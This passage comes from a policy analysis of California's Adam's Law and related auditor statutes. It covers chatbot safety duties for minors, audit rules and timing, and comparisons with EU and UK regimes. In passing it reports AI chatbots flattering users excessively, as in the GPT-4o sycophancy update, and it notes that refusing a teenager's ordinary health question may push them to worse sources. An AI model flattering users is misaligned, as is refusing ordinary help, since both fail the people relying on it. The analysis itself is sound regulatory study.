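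SB 243 also required companies to do three things for users they know to be minors: tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Adam's Law deletes these rules when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements do not start until 1 July. As the final text is worded, neither set will apply during those six months.

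### The act as a version of the loop

The duties for companies that admit children correspond to most stages of the assurance loop.

| Stage | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Attention to four kinds of harm: physical or financial, severe psychological, serious intrusion on privacy, unlawful discrimination | How much harm is too much |
| Test | A risk assessment before a new or substantially modified chatbot becomes available | Which tests to run, and how many |
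| Release | Documented measures that reasonably reduce the risks found | Whether anyone outside the company must agree |
| Monitoring | A crisis protocol, and reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour | How often those measures fail in real use |
| Investigation | A channel through which outsiders can report incidents to the company | Whether the company must investigate or reply |
| Change | A new risk assessment after a substantial modification | Smaller changes, and changes outside the product |
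| Audit | A first audit by 2029, then one every two years | What the chatbot's failure rate is |

The risk assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the company's methods, including the public benchmarks and research it consulted. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why, which is sensible because a model's training data may have included public test questions. The company keeps the assessment and publishes a child safety policy, which describes its protections in general terms. No regulator has to approve the assessment before the release.

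A June draft, described in the committee's analysis, required assessments to consider data from actual use. The legislature removed that requirement during the summer, and the final text does not mention such data, so a company could meet the assessment duty with laboratory tests alone. The maker of the example assistant could truthfully tell the state that 5,000 prompts produced no unsafe answers, even while its own daily samples showed that the live product was over its limit.

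The 14 kinds of behaviour are more specific than the four harms and include encouraging disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and using excessive praise or flattery. A company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent them, whereas the maker's dieting claim sets a numerical limit. A court might accept the assurance case behind that limit as evidence of reasonable measures, or might decide that the maker could easily have improved the product by extending the stricter dieting rules to everyone.

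Some of the default settings address harms that can arise even when no single answer is bad. Unless a parent changes them, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. Memory of past conversations is off for children under 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company can turn it on if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. The ban on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so the company could still track whether the same teenager asks about fasting every night.

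#### Crisis protocols and parents

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the final text, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and preserve the relevant records for at least three years.

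The duty begins when the company "determines" that a threat exists, so a conversation its classifier misses does not trigger the duty. This matters because ChatGPT sent no alerts to parents when the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts discussed suicide. A prosecutor could still argue that a protocol does not reduce the risk as the act requires if it regularly misses explicit statements, but would first need evidence of how often it misses them.

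### Substantial modifications

Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". "Its" refers to the chatbot, so a change to the system prompt can count even if the model stays the same. Improvements count too. The act does not define "materially", but on the natural reading a new version number alone is not enough.

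Applied to the example assistant, the definition gives clear answers for the largest and smallest updates and leaves much uncertainty in between.

| Event | New risk assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to an entirely new model | Almost certainly | Performance changes on nearly every subject |
| Memory turned on for 16- and 17-year-olds | Almost certainly | It is a new function |
| System prompt line asking for shorter answers | Unclear | The maker has to test the line to learn whether its effect is material |
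| Twenty small patches to the search tool | Probably not | No single patch is material, and the act has no rule for adding them up |
| Unannounced update by the model's supplier | Possibly | The change may be material, but the maker doesn't know about it |
| Server fault that sends some conversations to the wrong machines | Probably not | Nobody released an update to the chatbot |
| New diet craze among teenagers | No | The product is the same |
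| New button colour | No | It affects neither functionality nor performance |

The prompt line is the most troubling case because an assessment is due before the release, but the harm may appear only afterwards. In the audit described in the previous section, staff classed such a line as a patch, and it removed warnings about alcohol for 23 days. The act does not specify whether a court should judge an update by what the company expected or by what happened.

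OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company expected to be subtle, raises the same question. Even a formal risk assessment might have missed the update's sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's tests measured. Adam's Law would give companies a strong reason to test for excessive flattery by listing it among the behaviours to prevent in children's chats.

A maker could use an evidence register like the one Srivastava proposes to decide in advance which doubtful changes count as substantial. Any change that calls for a retest of a claim about children would count. This rule is probably stricter than the act requires, but staff would not have to debate the meaning of "materially" before every release. The act requires no assessment while the product stays the same, so the maker would need its own schedule of reviews to cover the diet craze.

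### When an audit is due

A company with a chatbot already on the market needs its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, and a chatbot launched later needs one before launch. Further audits follow every two years. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next audit would come a year later on average, while the GPT-4o update lasted less than a week.

For this reason the act also requires an audit before a substantial modification "for which the applicable risk assessment shows an increased child safety risk". On the natural reading, this duty starts only after the first audit. Until then, a company that has assessed a new version as riskier for children can release it without any outside check, as long as it documents reasonable measures to reduce the risk.

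The company's own assessment determines whether the extra audit is due, so a company that tests less is less likely to find an increase in harmful answers that would require the audit. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of harmful dieting advice from one to two per 1,000 relevant conversations. If the company tests only 500 conversations, it has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

A very literal reading would cause the opposite problem. Suppose the old and new versions are equally safe, and each gives an average of three harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations. The new version will still give more harmful answers than the old one about 42% of the time, by chance. If every such result led to an audit, the maker would pay for many audits of harmless updates. The maker should decide what counts as an increase before it sees the results, and the auditor can later check whether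 it followed that rule.

#### The two audit sections

The act contains two versions of its audit section. The second applies if another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. Otherwise the first applies.

AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, when California's Secretary of State chaptered it. Its text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains no urgency clause. GovBuddy explains that most California bills signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next unless they have such a clause or set their own date. AB 1405 should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, which is just in time, so the second version should apply. Most of AB 1405's duties do not begin until 2029, but a statute can take effect before its duties begin.

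The choice matters because the first version has its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version instead relies on AB 1405, which has independence rules but requires only a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law. The official digest at the top of Adam's Law mentions the perjury signature, which will mislead anyone who reads only the digest.

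#### What the auditor reports

Under the second version, the report must include:

- the company's policies for meeting each requirement
- its measures against harm, with the tests of whether they work
- its internal controls over crisis protocols, default settings, advertising and children's data
- any material departures from the act, with an explanation
- a detailed assessment of those controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to run them and given them real power

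The last item could reveal whether the head of youth safety can stop a release. The list covers controls thoroughly and includes whether staff follow them. It does not require the auditor to measure the chatbot's behaviour, so the auditor may describe the company's tests in the report without rerunning any of them.

The auditor is entitled to the documents reasonably necessary for the work, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must keep the full report while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. It must send the state's Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and post a shorter one on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, and must keep it confidential.

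The company writes both summaries itself, and an officer confirms the one for the Attorney General, though not under penalty of perjury. If the company plays down a serious finding in its summary, the Attorney General may never have reason to request the report. The June draft would have sent every report to the Attorney General and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final text dropped both provisions.

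Companies with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year need no audit until 2032. They still have to assess risks, maintain a crisis protocol and apply the default settings. A small company selling an app made purely for companionship could therefore avoid audits for several years, even if its users were more emotionally attached to the chatbot than ChatGPT users are to ChatGPT.

### Who may audit

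AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can carry out audits, including child safety audits, of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must give the agency a description of their methods and any certifications, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

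Under AB 1405, registered auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. These rules fill some of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. An earlier draft of the bill also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text does not. The company still chooses and pays the auditor.

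The auditor's report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess, and any material gaps in access. If the maker of the example assistant withheld the record of its dismissed alarm, the report would have to mention the gap, provided the auditor knew the record existed.

Existing chatbots need their first audit by 1 January 2029, the same day auditor registration becomes mandatory. A company that finishes its audit in 2028 could therefore use an unregistered auditor, and AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered ones. Unless the agency opens its registry early, the first audits may have little to protect their independence beyond the words "independent third-party auditor" in the definition.

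A third California act, SB 813, creates a voluntary designation for auditors. By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence, and can withdraw the designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest. No company has to hire a designated auditor (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under these standards is relevant but does not decide the case.

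Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws on auditors are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements but welcomed California's laws as a step in the right direction.

### Penalties

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If 20,000 Californian teenagers used the example assistant, one negligent violation that affected all of them could cost up to $100 million. The act does not define "affected", so the total would depend on whether a court counted every child who used the product or only those who received a harmful answer.

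A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. These lawsuits can concern the crisis protocol, the safeguards, the default settings, the notices that the user is talking to an AI, and the 14 kinds of behaviour. They can't concern a missing risk assessment or audit, which only prosecutors can pursue. Enforcement of the parts of the act closest to continuous assurance therefore depends on prosecutors, who may not know that a company has skipped an assessment. The Attorney General must open a channel for consumers' complaints by 2028, but consumers are also unlikely to know about a skipped assessment.

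### Objections to the California rules

#### Cost

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, though the coalition's April letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (CalChamber, 2026), called the bill an important step in the right direction. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the coalition argued that audits under European law are expensive and ineffective and lead to a continuous loop of auditing. TechNet, a trade association, added that outside audits do not necessarily improve safety more than strong internal testing does. The American Innovators Network argued that the costs would burden startups most.

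The legislature addressed several of these objections. It required audits every two years instead of every year, as the campaign group Oakland Privacy had also recommended, and exempted smaller companies until 2032. One assessment or audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and a company can reuse work done for another law if the scope is similar. TechNet's point about effectiveness is harder to answer, because there is little evidence that audits make AI products safer. There is also little evidence to support internal testing on its own, and parents can't see a company's internal tests.

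A related objection is that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the Chamber told legislators that AB 1405 was premature for this reason and warned that a registry without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give AI the same kind of public confidence. His comparison depends on AI auditors having rules as detailed as those of accountants. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which partly supports Bennett's point.

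#### Age checks and privacy

To protect children, a company has to know which users are children, and finding out can intrude on everyone's privacy. California addresses this for apps with an age signal. A parent or other user enters an age when setting up a device, and the operating system passes on only an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over), so the company doesn't need to see a birth date or an identity document.

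Eichen and Leong explain that the signal may not be enough to establish someone's age when they use a chatbot through a web browser. The company then has to meet a standard from California's law on social media. The state's proposed regulations allow it to estimate age from a facial scan, check government identification or use cryptographic methods that confirm only whether the person is a minor. Asking users their age is not enough. Facial scans and identity documents are sensitive, and adults would have to provide them too. Cryptographic methods avoid much of this privacy problem, provided the company that checks the age handles the underlying documents safely.

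A company can avoid age checks by treating everyone as a child. But it would then limit adults to two hours a day until it actually knew they were adults. Most makers of general chatbots will probably prefer to check ages.

No method solves the problem of shared devices. If a 15-year-old uses a parent's tablet, the signal will show an adult user. As in the dieting case, a maker can reduce the harm from such errors by applying its most important safety rules to all ages, which requires no extra data.

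#### Rules that are hard to apply

TechNet objected that fixed time limits suit a companionship app better than a study tool used by a 17-year-old. A parent can change the limits, but a teenager without a linked parent account must keep them and may be cut off in the middle of an assignment. The Chamber's coalition complained that a ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child does not separate harmful conduct from ordinary help. If a 16-year-old with a headache asks the example assistant for a safe dose of painkiller, the right answer could look like treatment. Refusing is the cautious response, but it may send the teenager to a worse source.

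The final text is clearer on flattery. The June draft banned "excessively sycophantic" responses, defined partly by whether they served to keep users engaged. The American Innovators Network argued that this was too vague and might violate the constitutional right to free speech. The legislature replaced that wording with praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Graders can apply that test to a conversation without guessing the company's motives, although they will still disagree about some cases.

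### How the European rules compare

The European Union's AI Act contains the monitoring duty that California left out. The maker of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if somebody has died. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delay these duties until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

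General conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not apply to the example assistant even when a teenager talks to it about dieting. They would apply only if its maker offered it for a listed purpose, such as marking exams, or as a medical device.

For high-risk systems, the EU defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A maker can therefore get some future changes assessed in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. The EU definition suits assurance better than California's because it depends on whether a change undermines the earlier evidence, not on how much the product changes. For example, it would more easily cover a one-line edit that removed safety warnings.

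Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Companies that provide the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the duties fall on the model's provider, these rules may make nobody responsible for an error in the example assistant's system prompt or search tool if the assistant's maker rents its model.

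The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act covers a chatbot that is part of such a service, as Grok is part of X, or one whose search function the Commission treats as a search engine. These companies must assess their risks every year and before launching a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must publish the audit report, with redactions, and respond to its recommendations. European parents can therefore read more about an audited service than Californian parents will be able to. But the act was written for platforms that distribute content, so an audit may reveal little about private conversations between a person and a chatbot.

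### Testing chatbots like goods in the UK

One question under debate in the UK is whether chatbot makers should have to show that their products are safe before selling them, as makers of toys and electrical goods do. The proposal is attractive because it would put the burden of proof on the company before any child used the product.

A manufacturer can test a sample of a toy because all copies are the same and don't change. The example assistant may change several times in the month after its test, so a parent could learn little about Release 14 from a certificate for Release 12. A similar British law would need its own definition of a substantial modification, and would have the same difficulty with small prompt changes as California's law.

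Product safety law also applies after the sale, a point that supporters of the comparison could emphasize more. British producers of consumer goods must stay informed about the risks of what they have sold, which can include testing samples and investigating complaints. If they discover that a product is dangerous, they must tell the authorities and, if necessary, recall it. If Parliament applied those duties to chatbots, the maker of the example assistant would have to investigate the 14 complaints about missing alcohol warnings, whereas Adam's Law requires it only to provide a way to send them.
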